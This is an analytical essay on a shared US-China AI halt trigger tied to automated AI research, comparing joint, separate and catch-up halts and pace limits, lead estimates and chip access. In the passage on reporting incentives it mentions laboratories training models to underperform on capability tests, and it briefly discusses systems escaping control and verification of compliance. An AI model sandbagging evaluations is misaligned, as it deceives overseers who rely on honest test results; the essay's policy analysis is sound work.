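# How a shared AI halt trigger costs the leading and the trailing power differently

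## What a shared halt trigger is and how far apart the two countries are

A halt trigger is a stated AI capability whose appearance obliges the parties to an agreement to stop training more capable systems. Unlike a ban or a moratorium, it stops nothing on the day of signing. Companies go on building and selling their models, and the obligation begins only when tests show that some system has the stated capability. A trigger is shared when several states accept it in the same words. Acceptance would matter most from the United States, whose laboratories are ahead, and China, whose laboratories come next. Here, the United States is the leader, China is the follower, and the lead is the number of months the follower needs to match what the leader can already do.

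Frontier training means building the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A laboratory runs enormous amounts of text, code and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and corrects those numbers until the model does its tasks well. This takes processing power, called compute, and a laboratory's supply depends mainly on the number and quality of its chips. More compute has generally produced better models, which is why *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes many Chinese companies as "compute-poor".

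An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify it and nobody can recall it. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American laboratories do not publish their models' parameters. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It lets a laboratory gain part of an ability without repeating all the work that first produced it.

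### From a named capability to a halt

A 2025 article in the South China Morning Post argued for tying a limit to a capability instead of a date. Neither government wants to regulate alone, since the other might use the time to pull ahead, and a treaty that binds both addresses that worry. Some company heads expect human-level AI within two or three years, while sceptics think it could take a decade. Both camps can sign a conditional treaty because it restricts little until the danger is close.

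Suppose that the two governments choose, as the trigger, AI that can carry out AI research without people. Such a system would propose a change to how models learn, write the code, run the experiments, judge the results and train its successor. Both governments have grounds to fear it, because each generation of models could produce a better one faster than people can check the last, and a system that escapes control in one country can do damage in the other. The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, sees a further motive for Beijing, because a rogue system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The party probably expects such a system to come from an American laboratory under commercial pressure, since it believes that it controls its own laboratories.

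The parties then have to define the trigger precisely, but AI research passes from people to machines gradually. A model may write nearly all of a laboratory's code while people still choose which experiments get the chips. A trigger set at a system that improves on the best existing model without human help would be clear but might come too late. One set at a system that does half of the work would come earlier but leave far more room for dispute. The Center for American Progress recommends starting with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", as distinct from commercial competition, and widening it over time.

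The next step is testing, and some of what it requires already exists. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a score) in five fields, including cyber skills, software engineering and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks, including one that CAISI built, use non-public problems to keep developers from training on the answers. A test for automated research might be similar. Evaluators would give the model a set of open engineering problems in AI, withhold all help, and compare its results with what human researchers achieve in the same time.

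Testing for a shared halt trigger would differ greatly from testing DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model that anybody can download. The testers would need access to models before their release, because a trigger that relied on published models would fire only after the dangerous system had been in use inside a laboratory for some time. The South China Morning Post article proposes giving this job to the international network of AI safety institutes, which at the time had no Chinese member. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods is still far less than giving the other side's testers access to unreleased models.

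A test result doesn't halt work until someone with the authority to do so declares that a system has crossed the line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described a smaller version of this problem to VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said that before the two governments can warn each other about AI accidents, each needs domestic rules that make its companies report them, and then both need to agree on how serious an accident must be before one tells the other. A halt trigger also needs reporting rules and an agreed threshold, but companies would have more reason not to report, because reporting a crossing would shut down their own most valuable work. The agreement must also settle whether a crossing in one country halts work in both or only in that one, and much of what each country stands to lose depends on that choice.

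The simplest halt rule to write down is a cap on the compute anyone may use to train a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, analyzes such an agreement and notes that a cap does not stop progress, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models that stay under it. A halt may therefore be a pace limit in practice, capping how fast capabilities grow. Enforcement is also uncertain. Under some proposals, the signatories would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Finke assumes weaker enforcement, in which a state keeps its word mainly because breaking it would damage its reputation.

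A halt also needs a way to end. Finke reviewed treaties ranging from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and found none with specific criteria for when the whole treaty should lapse. They mainly deal with a member that wants to leave early. A fixed term with a vote on renewal would be easy to verify, but developers who expected the vote to fail could spend the term preparing to resume work at full speed. A council of experts could judge whether the risk has fallen, though a government might rate the dangers differently and resent being overruled.

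Finke's recommendation combines several of these. The halt would last for a fixed period, and a new organisation, founded at the start, would work out what has to be true before development can safely continue. For automated research, the condition might be a reliable way to check what one model has built into the next. Any member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has yet taken to build a frontier data centre. The notice period has to be short enough for members to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement starts building one.

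### The measured lead

Finke assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that what each party wants from an agreement may depend sensitively on the size of that gap. The number comes from Epoch AI, which finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

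This comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. A combined scale stays useful longer than any one benchmark, which can't distinguish the best models once they answer nearly everything correctly. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven months of progress is about eight points.

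Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, has an index value of 154, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released that September, has 145. At the frontier's rate of progress, that nine-point gap equals a little under eight months, close to the seven-month average. But the uncertainty interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 140 to 153, and those 13 points equal nearly a year of progress. The average is more reliable than the gap between any single pair because it draws on many models.

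It is also getting old. Epoch AI's page still gave seven months at the end of November 2026, but the newest models in the table beneath it date from December 2025. Measurements from 2026 point in somewhat different directions:

| Source | What it compared | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023, many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, spring 2026, nine benchmarks | about 8 months |

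The case for a shorter lead rests largely on Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might have collapsed. Kimi K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking, which is based on people's votes for the better of two answers.

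A ranking by popular vote is weak evidence of research ability, however, and more detailed assessments were more cautious. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six, and thought its benchmark scores probably overstated its ability. CAISI published only a preliminary comparison, in which the model's cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute placed two other Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whatever their country of origin, have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

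These figures suggest that the public gap narrowed during 2026 but did not close. Seven months is still a reasonable working estimate, though four or five would also fit much of the recent evidence.

All of these comparisons leave out models that outsiders cannot use. According to an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. In one well-known case, Anthropic held back its model Mythos because its hacking abilities were so strong. The model's debut alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

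Suppose an American laboratory finishes training an automated researcher in January and releases it in March, while a Chinese laboratory finishes an equal system in October and releases it immediately. The releases are seven months apart, but the systems were finished nine months apart. The ChinaTalk analysis adds the same two months to Epoch AI's average gap. The size of that correction is one writer's personal estimate, which nobody outside the laboratories can check, but its direction is hard to dispute. The longer figure is the relevant one for a halt trigger because the parties would be testing models inside the laboratory.

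A lead in months also doesn't translate simply into a lead in ability. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that the length of software tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long a person takes to do them, has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a laboratory seven months ahead has models that can handle tasks more than three times as long as its rival's can, and one nine months ahead has models that can handle tasks nearly five times as long. The gap in ability may therefore not shrink even if the lead in months does, which is what thezvi meant by "the months are denser now".

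scaling01 also separates two quantities that most discussions of the gap run together. One looks backward and measures how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands today. Epoch AI's average is of this type. The other looks forward and measures how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position, which is the meaning of "lead" here. If both countries advance at the same speed, the two numbers agree. If a shortage of chips slows the follower down, the wait ahead of it is longer than the backward-looking figure suggests, and if it can learn cheaply from the leader's models, the wait is shorter. A halt would change the speed of one side or both, so past gaps can only be a starting point for working out what it would cost.

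### What the two governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have not agreed on a halt trigger. As of December 2026, their governments have a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, first held in September under their trade consultations, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They have also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, but Bessent gave no start date in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

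Neither arrangement obliges a laboratory to stop training anything, and a proposal to go further would meet long-standing Chinese suspicion. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". Their fear of uncontrolled AI may be as real as Washington's. But with a lead of seven to nine months, an American laboratory would probably be the first to build the automated researcher, so a halt would come when the United States already had such a system and China was still working towards one. A rule that both countries have reason to want might still fail because it burdens them unequally.

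## How the halt rule divides the cost

A hypothetical treaty has one operative sentence, which requires the parties to stop training more capable systems once an AI system can carry out AI research without people. In January, an American laboratory finds that its newest model can do this and stops training more capable ones. The sentence doesn't specify whose system must reach the threshold, so it is unclear whether Chinese laboratories must stop on the same day. At least three rules fit the wording, and they affect the American lead very differently. A fourth, the pace limit, would need different wording because it slows both countries instead of stopping them.

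### Three ways to stop and one to slow down

Under a joint halt, both states stop as soon as anyone crosses the threshold. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes roughly this kind of halt. The news site Semafor reported that the group wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a mathematical model of such pauses by the economist Gan (2026), gives the plan's timetable as an agreement in 2029, a pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and a restart in 2040.

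Under a separate halt, each state stops only when its own systems cross the threshold. The American laboratory would stop in January, and Chinese laboratories would keep training until one of their own models crossed it. For the first few months, this would look the same as a halt by one country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, estimates that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

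A catch-up halt also stops the leader when it crosses the threshold, but it lets the follower advance until it matches the leader's best system. Both then stay at that level. This differs from a separate halt if the leader's system is some way past the threshold when it stops, because the follower may build a system past the threshold too.

A pace limit lets both states keep advancing but caps their speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats slowing down and stopping as a mild and an intense version of the same restriction on new training runs. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, describes a limit that could work either way. American companies would have to spend, say, 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 percent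 for making models more capable. Raising the customers' share to 100 percent would turn the pace limit into a halt.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also proposes a conditional pace limit. If automated AI research passes a danger threshold, policy should move chips and staff towards serving customers, new applications and safety work. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. Both states give up far less under such a rule than under a halt, but the rule also does less to prevent the danger that the trigger was meant to detect.

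### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Capability is measured in months of normal frontier progress. The gap at the moment of crossing, G, is 7, the distance the frontier usually covers in seven months. The halt lasts H months, here 12. While the leader stands still, the follower moves at r times the frontier's normal speed.

Under a joint halt, neither side moves, so the gap is still 7 at the end. Under a separate halt, the follower covers r × H while the leader waits, and the gap at the end is

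**max(0, G − rH)**

which means the larger of zero and G − rH. If r is 1, the follower draws level in the seventh month. It has then crossed the threshold itself and has to stop, which is why the gap goes no lower than zero. If r is 0.5, the follower covers 6 in the 12 months and finishes 1 behind.

Suppose the leader's system was 2 past the threshold before anyone noticed. The follower starts 7 behind that system but only 5 below the threshold. Under a separate halt, the follower must stop at the threshold, so the gap cannot fall below 2, however fast the follower moves or however long the leader waits. A catch-up halt allows the gap to fall below 2, but only by letting a second country build a system that both governments consider dangerous.

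| Rule | Who stops, and when | Gap after 12 months, r = 1 | Gap after 12 months, r = 0.5 | Gap if the leader overshot by 2 (r = 1; r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint halt | Both, at the first crossing | 7 | 7 | 7; 7 |
| Separate halt | Each, at its own crossing | 0 | 1 | 2; 2 |
| Catch-up halt | The leader at its crossing, the follower on drawing level | 0 | 1 | 0; 1 |
| Pace limit, half speed for both | Neither | 7 | 7 | 7; 7 |

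In the last row, r has no effect because the limit sets both sides' speeds. Both sides advance equally each month, so the gap in capability stays at 7. But the follower now needs 14 months to reach the leader's current position, so the lead measured in months has doubled.

The value of r could well be below 1 because, as the newsletter essay *America First* speculates, Chinese laboratories learn partly from American models and would have less to learn from if those models stopped improving. It would probably also change over time. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, so r averages 0.5. The follower starts at full speed and slows down as it has less left to copy.

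The leader therefore loses its lead fastest in the early months of a separate halt. In the simplest version of Gan's equations, if copying supplies 80 percent of the follower's initial speed, a gap of 7 shrinks to about 2.7 in six months and to about 0.5 in 12. A steady r of 0.5 would have left a gap of 4 after six months. The inputs are uncertain, however, because Gan took the 12-month catch-up time from a judgment by the AI Futures Project and worked backwards from it to the share that comes from copying.

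For a long halt, the exact value of r hardly matters. Finke recommends an initial term of five years, Plan A's pause also lasts five years, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. Over 60 months, any r above about 0.12 erases a gap of 7 months. A leader that accepted a separate halt of that length should expect to lose its whole lead, apart from any overshoot.

A pace limit can also apply to only one side. If only the leader slowed to half speed, then under the same equations the gap would fall to about 3.7 after a year and eventually settle near 2.6. The follower would never overtake the leader, because at that gap its own research and what it could still copy would together only match the leader's reduced speed.

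But one-sided limits may also raise the risk of catastrophe, which is a worse problem than the lost lead. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down is most valuable late, when AI systems are strongest and mistakes are most dangerous. Gan finds that this is also when a racing follower can catch up. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A monthly cap on risk that binds only the leader raises it to 97 percent, and a rule that makes the leader do its research with older models raises it to 87 percent. Gan starts from a pessimistic assumption, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from the leader's development alone, so the direction of the change is more informative than the numbers.

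### What the leader pays for arriving first

A leader that halts alone most obviously gives up some of its lead. The Institute for Progress values the American lead as time to manage the risks of automated research and as leverage in negotiations, and a separate halt uses up that time. The institute thinks stricter policy could, in the best case, extend the lead to more than two years. A leader 24 months ahead could halt alone for 12 months and still be at least 12 months ahead, but one seven months ahead could fall behind during a halt that long.

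A joint halt preserves the gap, but the leader still gives something up. Scher and colleagues, whose treaty would bind both countries, concede that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". In the example, the United States would still be 7 ahead, but it would lose the chance to build that lead into a decisive one.

American companies would also lose revenue from new models during a halt, although they could sell more of what they have. According to the Institute for Progress, leading AI companies now use more of their compute to develop new models than to serve the public, and a halt would free much of it for paying customers. How much those customers would pay depends on the halt rule. Under a joint halt, the leader's best model would remain the best in the world for a year, whereas under a separate halt with r at 1, a Chinese company would be selling an equally good model after seven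 months.

The leader would also face inspection first. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors initially get continuing physical access to AI chips, and nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (high-end Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues count leaks of sensitive information among the draft's drawbacks. Less intrusive methods exist in theory, such as metering a data centre's power draw to infer what its chips are doing, but the Institute for Progress reports that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide work on verification technology.

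Under a joint halt, both countries would open their data centres to inspectors at the same time. Under a separate halt, inspectors would be inside American facilities while Chinese laboratories were still training, and anything that leaked could raise r. Theft would be worse than a leak, because a successful theft would reduce the gap to zero under any of the four rules. The Institute for Progress judges that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal a model's parameters, and it expects a system capable of fully automated research to be a priority target.

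However, the leader keeps its strongest existing systems, because a rule that stops training does not by itself stop anyone from using what they have already trained. The leader would therefore have an automated researcher during the halt, while a joint halt would leave the follower without one.

Scher and colleagues warn that an AI able to do much of the work of AI development could find more efficient algorithms, which could make up for the limits on hardware. Governments would then have to control how people run the system as well as what they train. This is one reason the draft would stop both countries before such a system exists.

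To limit the leader's use of its newest system, the AI Futures Project also suggests allowing companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If the rule bound only a leader that was seven months ahead, its researchers would work with tools two months behind the follower's newest model. If it bound both, the follower's tools would also be nine months old, and the leader's would still be seven months ahead of them.

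### What the follower gives up

Under a joint halt, the follower has to stop because the leader crossed the threshold. The day before the halt, the follower was seven months from matching the leader's current system. The 12-month halt extends that to 19 months. If the leader stopped exactly at the threshold, everything the follower would have built in the original seven months would be below it. The rule therefore keeps the follower from developing systems that the leader already runs and that neither government has called too dangerous to build.

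The follower could also argue that its own restraint adds little safety. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent if only the leader pauses, and to 27 percent if both do. On those numbers, requiring the follower to pause as well mainly protects the leader's position.

One good reply to this is that a joint pause can last longer. A leader that pauses alone has to resume after 12 months or be overtaken, while in the same scenario a 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7 percent. Another is that the low figures assume the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them completes the transition to AI that outdoes top experts in every field. Without that assumption, the risk is 94 percent if only the leader pauses and 79 percent even with a 24-month joint pause. Much of the risk then comes from the follower's own systems,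 so its restraint matters a great deal.

Under a separate halt, the follower has no obligation until it crosses the threshold itself. Until then, it keeps training, sells new models and narrows the gap. A catch-up halt takes away only its chance to overtake the leader, but leaves it with a dangerous, hastily built system on its own soil. Under a pace limit, the follower's laboratories stay in business and its models keep improving, but it spends twice as long exposed to whatever the leader can do with better models.

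### Who is better placed to restart

The way a halt ends can undo the follower's gains during it. In the separate halt with r at 1, the two countries restart level if they restart on the same date. But if each must halt for its own full 12 months, the leader resumes in month 12, while the follower, which crossed in month 7, cannot resume until month 19, when the leader is 7 months ahead again.

With r at 0.5, the follower is still 1 short of the threshold when the leader resumes. Suppose the follower then returns to normal speed, crosses the threshold in month 13 and stops until month 25. By then the leader has been moving for 13 months and is 13 ahead, nearly twice its original lead. A rule that appears to favour the follower can therefore end up favouring the leader, depending on its clause for counting the 12 months.

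After a joint halt, both powers restart together with the gap still at seven months, but those seven months may now mean a larger difference in capability. In Gan's scenario, AI development at full speed takes 18 months to get from automating the engineering side of AI research to outdoing top experts in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three, because better models speed up the research. If the follower took the same path seven months behind the leader, it would be only about a quarter of the way through when the leader finished.

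The leader is also better placed to end the halt. If restarting requires a reliable way to check what one model has built into the next, the laboratory that owns an automated researcher can test its methods on that system. The follower would have only weaker systems to test on and would have to accept much of the evidence without verifying it.

Both sides could use the halt to prepare for its end. The AI Futures Project warns that even if companies are only allowed to serve customers, they might generate training data in advance, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. Both countries could also keep installing chips, which would help whichever could get more.

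A leader that loses its lead during a halt can still regain it. Gan describes a case where the leader observes a 36-month pause while the follower secretly advances from the first day. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen systems, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, because a follower with nobody left to copy advances at only about 13 percent of the leader's pace. That percentage is based on the same assumed catch-up time as before. If Chinese laboratories rely less on copying than assumed, the leader would find it much harder to recover.

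That case also shows how a joint halt can turn into something like a separate one if the follower restarts in secret, leaving the leader halted alone without knowing it. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing while both sides comply, so the time the follower would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months at the start of the halt to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover the cheating would find it in time if it began at the start of the halt, but not if it began a year later.

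A halt that brings the two countries level is even harder to sustain, because whichever country cheats is immediately ahead. Gan therefore asks how long two equal countries could maintain a pause if cheating benefited the cheater only after it had produced a 12-month lead. With illustrative values for what each country stands to gain and for the cost of monitoring, the agreement can last 12.4 months, compared with 18.9 in the main example, where the follower starts six months behind. The catch-up halt is better for the follower, but it removes the gap that makes cheating less tempting.

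### Which rule each side would choose

On self-interest alone, the leader should prefer a joint halt if it fears the capability, and a pace limit on both sides if it mostly wants to keep selling new models. Both rules hold the gap at 7. It should resist a separate halt with a common restart date, and it should like a catch-up halt least, because it must then wait for the follower to catch up. The follower does best under a catch-up halt, which closes the gap completely even if the leader overshot, and next best under a separate halt with a common restart date. A pace limit comes third because it at least lets the follower keep advancing, and a joint halt comes last.

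The follower might still sign a joint halt if the alternative were an unrestrained race. Gan assigns both countries the same values, in arbitrary units: 2.5 for a joint pause, 1.0 for a race, 3.2 for advancing in secret while the other side waits, and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. Both countries therefore do better in a joint pause than in a race.

These values assume that each country could expect half of the control over advanced AI if the race resumed. A country frozen seven months behind might reasonably expect less. If the leader's share is set at 60 percent in Gan's formulas, both countries are still better off than in a race, by 1.62 for the leader and 1.38 for the follower. But the follower's gain from cheating rather than complying rises from 0.7 to 1.06, and the agreement can hold only until month 2.9 instead of month 18.9. A joint halt may therefore be acceptable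 to the follower at signing but hard to sustain.

The Institute for Progress holds that near-term policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries, and none of the rules fully meets that test. A separate halt with a common restart date disadvantages the country that first admits crossing the threshold. A joint halt also stops a country that has not crossed it. The pace limit comes closest to meeting the test, but only if it binds both countries.

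If the text doesn't state the rule, each government has reason to plan for the reading that hurts it more. With r at 1, the two readings differ by 7 at the end of the halt. Washington has to consider that an American laboratory may report a crossing and stop, only for Beijing to point out that no Chinese system has crossed the threshold. For Beijing, the risk is that an announcement from California may force laboratories in Hangzhou to shut down when they are still months away from the threshold.

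The danger grows if each side prepares for the reading of the rule that is worse for it. A leader that expects to stop alone gains by reporting late, because each month it trains past the threshold adds a month to the smallest lead it can be left with. A laboratory might train its model to underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks and having automated auditors review the company's research, but that requires the kind of access a nervous leader would be most reluctant to grant. A follower that expects to be frozen in place gains by training as fast as it can before anyone declares that the threshold has been crossed.

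The treaty would only have to specify whose crossing counts, how far the other side may go, and whether the halt ends on one date or two. But with up to seven months at stake for each side, negotiators who want a deal signed may be tempted to leave those points vague. The two sides would then start arguing about them on the day of the first crossing, with American laboratories idle and Chinese ones still running.

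## What unequal access to chips does to each side's cost

The progress Chinese laboratories could make while American ones stood idle depends largely on China's access to chips. The worked example assigned each country a speed without accounting for how many chips it had. Chips account for much of the American lead, so they also affect how much of that lead the United States will have lost by the time training resumes after a slowdown.

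### From 16 times the compute to a lead in months

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, the institute concludes that this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.

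The conversion works through doublings. If each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of capability, then 16 times the compute is four doublings, and 13 months comes to 3.25 months per doubling. In general,

**lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)**

where log₂ is the number of doublings. Twice the compute is worth a little over three months, and four times the compute is worth 6.5. This assumes that the past relationship still holds and that a doubling helps a chip-rich laboratory as much as a chip-poor one.

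Chinese models actually trail by about 6.5 months rather than 13, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, an essay adapted from a podcast, this copying of American models helps Chinese companies as much as quadrupling their chips would. Quadrupling is two doublings, or 6.5 months. Subtracting that from 13 months leaves 6.5, the same gap that 80,000 Hours reports across dozens of AI tests.

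The neat fit is weaker support than it looks, because evidence on distillation is scarce and the institute relied on cases such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. The sum also leaves no room for other factors that might help Chinese laboratories. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes its benefits as very uneven across capabilities.

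Other estimates don't settle the matter. Saif Khan, a former US official, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* reports that his think tank is affiliated with the Institute for Progress, so his estimate is hardly independent. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives much larger numbers, describing a Chinese plan to keep the gap to one or two years, instead of four or five, by smuggling chips and stealing American advances.

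The compute ratio is also open to argument, because it depends on what one counts. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent, a ratio of about five to one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company, cites a study that expects 11 to one if Washington tightens its chip restrictions. And 80,000 Hours puts American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's. The same formula turns these ratios into very different leads:

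| What the ratio compares | US to China | Expected lead before any copying |
|---|---|---|
| National compute, 2025 (Just Security) | 5.3 to 1 | 8 months |
| National compute under tighter controls (Anthropic) | 11 to 1 | 11 months |
| Leading laboratories (Institute for Progress) | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| Production of AI computing power (80,000 Hours) | 50 to 1 | 18 months |

The laboratory ratio is a better guide than the national ratio to who can train the best model, because a model comes from one laboratory. If the national ratio were the right one, compute alone would account for roughly the gap that Epoch AI measures, and distillation would have added almost nothing. The AI Futures Project points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies, and that China could catch up or even take the lead if it concentrated its chips better. That has become harder. According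 to the Hindustan Times article from October 2026, each of America's tech giants has more advanced chips than all of their Chinese competitors combined.

### Money and export controls

Part of the gap comes from spending. Chan reported in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Chinese companies also have less income to spend. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

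The rest comes largely from US export controls. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The US restricted advanced AI chips and more of the tools for making them in 2022 and 2023, and added the fast memory that AI chips need in December 2024. In January 2026 it loosened the rules by approving sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but the Chinese government told the country's AI companies to hold off buying it to protect the domestic chip industry.

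Chinese companies have gotten around the controls by buying more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the limits, smuggling in better chips, and renting time on chips in other countries. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Chris McGuire relayed a White House claim that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Losing all of them would leave China with about a third of its compute and, by the formula, set it back about five months.

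Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Chinese models might now fall as much as nine months behind. But American laboratories strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time, so a wider gap wouldn't show which measure caused it.

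China's own factories can't yet make up the shortfall. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But Chan reports that domestic chips made up nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, while Nvidia alone had held at least 90 percent before 2023. Chan thinks the controls slow China in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the long run.

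### A limit on compute or a limit on capability

A cap on training compute and a capability threshold bind different countries. Suppose an American laboratory trains its largest model with 16 units of compute and a Chinese laboratory uses one. A cap of eight units forces the American laboratory to halve its next training run, which sets it back about three months. The Chinese laboratory can still increase its training compute eightfold before it reaches the cap, which amounts to almost ten months of progress.

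Export controls determine whether Chinese laboratories can ever train with eight units, as the American laboratory does. If they can buy chips freely, they eventually will, and the part of the American lead that comes from larger training runs will disappear. If they can't, the American laboratory keeps its eight-to-one advantage and loses only the three months to the cap.

A capability threshold applies regardless of how many chips a laboratory has, so it can bind a chip-poor country that finds efficient methods. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says export controls affect an "entire ecosystem" more than individual training runs. A country short of chips overall may still gather enough for one large model. Chan describes how Chinese laboratories get more from their chips by building models that use only some of their parameters at a time and by storing numbers less precisely.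 After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories released similar models within months, and Epoch AI notes that some of them used several times less training compute.

If a Chinese laboratory built an automated researcher this way under a separate halt, it would have to stop just as an American one would, but it would get much less from the system. If each copy needs the same amount of compute, a laboratory with 16 times the chips can run 16 times as many automated researchers. A compute cap, by contrast, might not have restricted the Chinese laboratory.

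Efficient methods probably won't bring the trailing power to the threshold first. Epoch AI doubts that these methods and the spread of ideas are enough to make up for the compute gap. ChinaTalk adds that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so they have at least as good a chance of finding the next improvement, and that American laboratories can also adopt Chinese discoveries. Still, a government betting on efficiency has reason to prefer a compute cap, and one betting on chips has reason to prefer a capability threshold.

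### How much ground the leader loses by giving up chips

By the formula, a leader that gives up half of its chips loses 3.25 months, not half of its progress, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute. The leader keeps the models it already has, so it falls behind its earlier schedule gradually, eventually by the full 3.25 months.

How much lead remains also depends on what copying does as the gap narrows. The essay from 80,000 Hours describes the benefit of distillation both as half of the gap and as four times as many chips. At a ratio of 16 to one these are equal, but they separate once the leader cuts back. The table shows where the lead would settle if the follower's own compute advantage over time did not change:

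| Compute the leader gives up | Ratio left | Lead before copying | Lead if copying closes half the gap | Lead if copying equals four times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | 0 |
| 90 percent | 1.6 to 1 | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | 0 |

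The "half the gap" column is probably more realistic because, as in Gan's model, a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. Even so, a deep cut takes away much of the leader's advantage. The AI Futures Project's example of a pace limit lets companies use 5 percent of their compute to make models more capable. That is a 90 percent cut for a company that now uses half of its compute this way. If the rule bound only American companies, their lead would shrink to about a month.

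The leader loses another 3.25 months with each further halving of its compute, but no number of halvings brings that compute to zero. The finding that a moderate slowdown loses the leader little time therefore doesn't apply to a complete halt, during which the follower keeps catching up for as long as the halt lasts.

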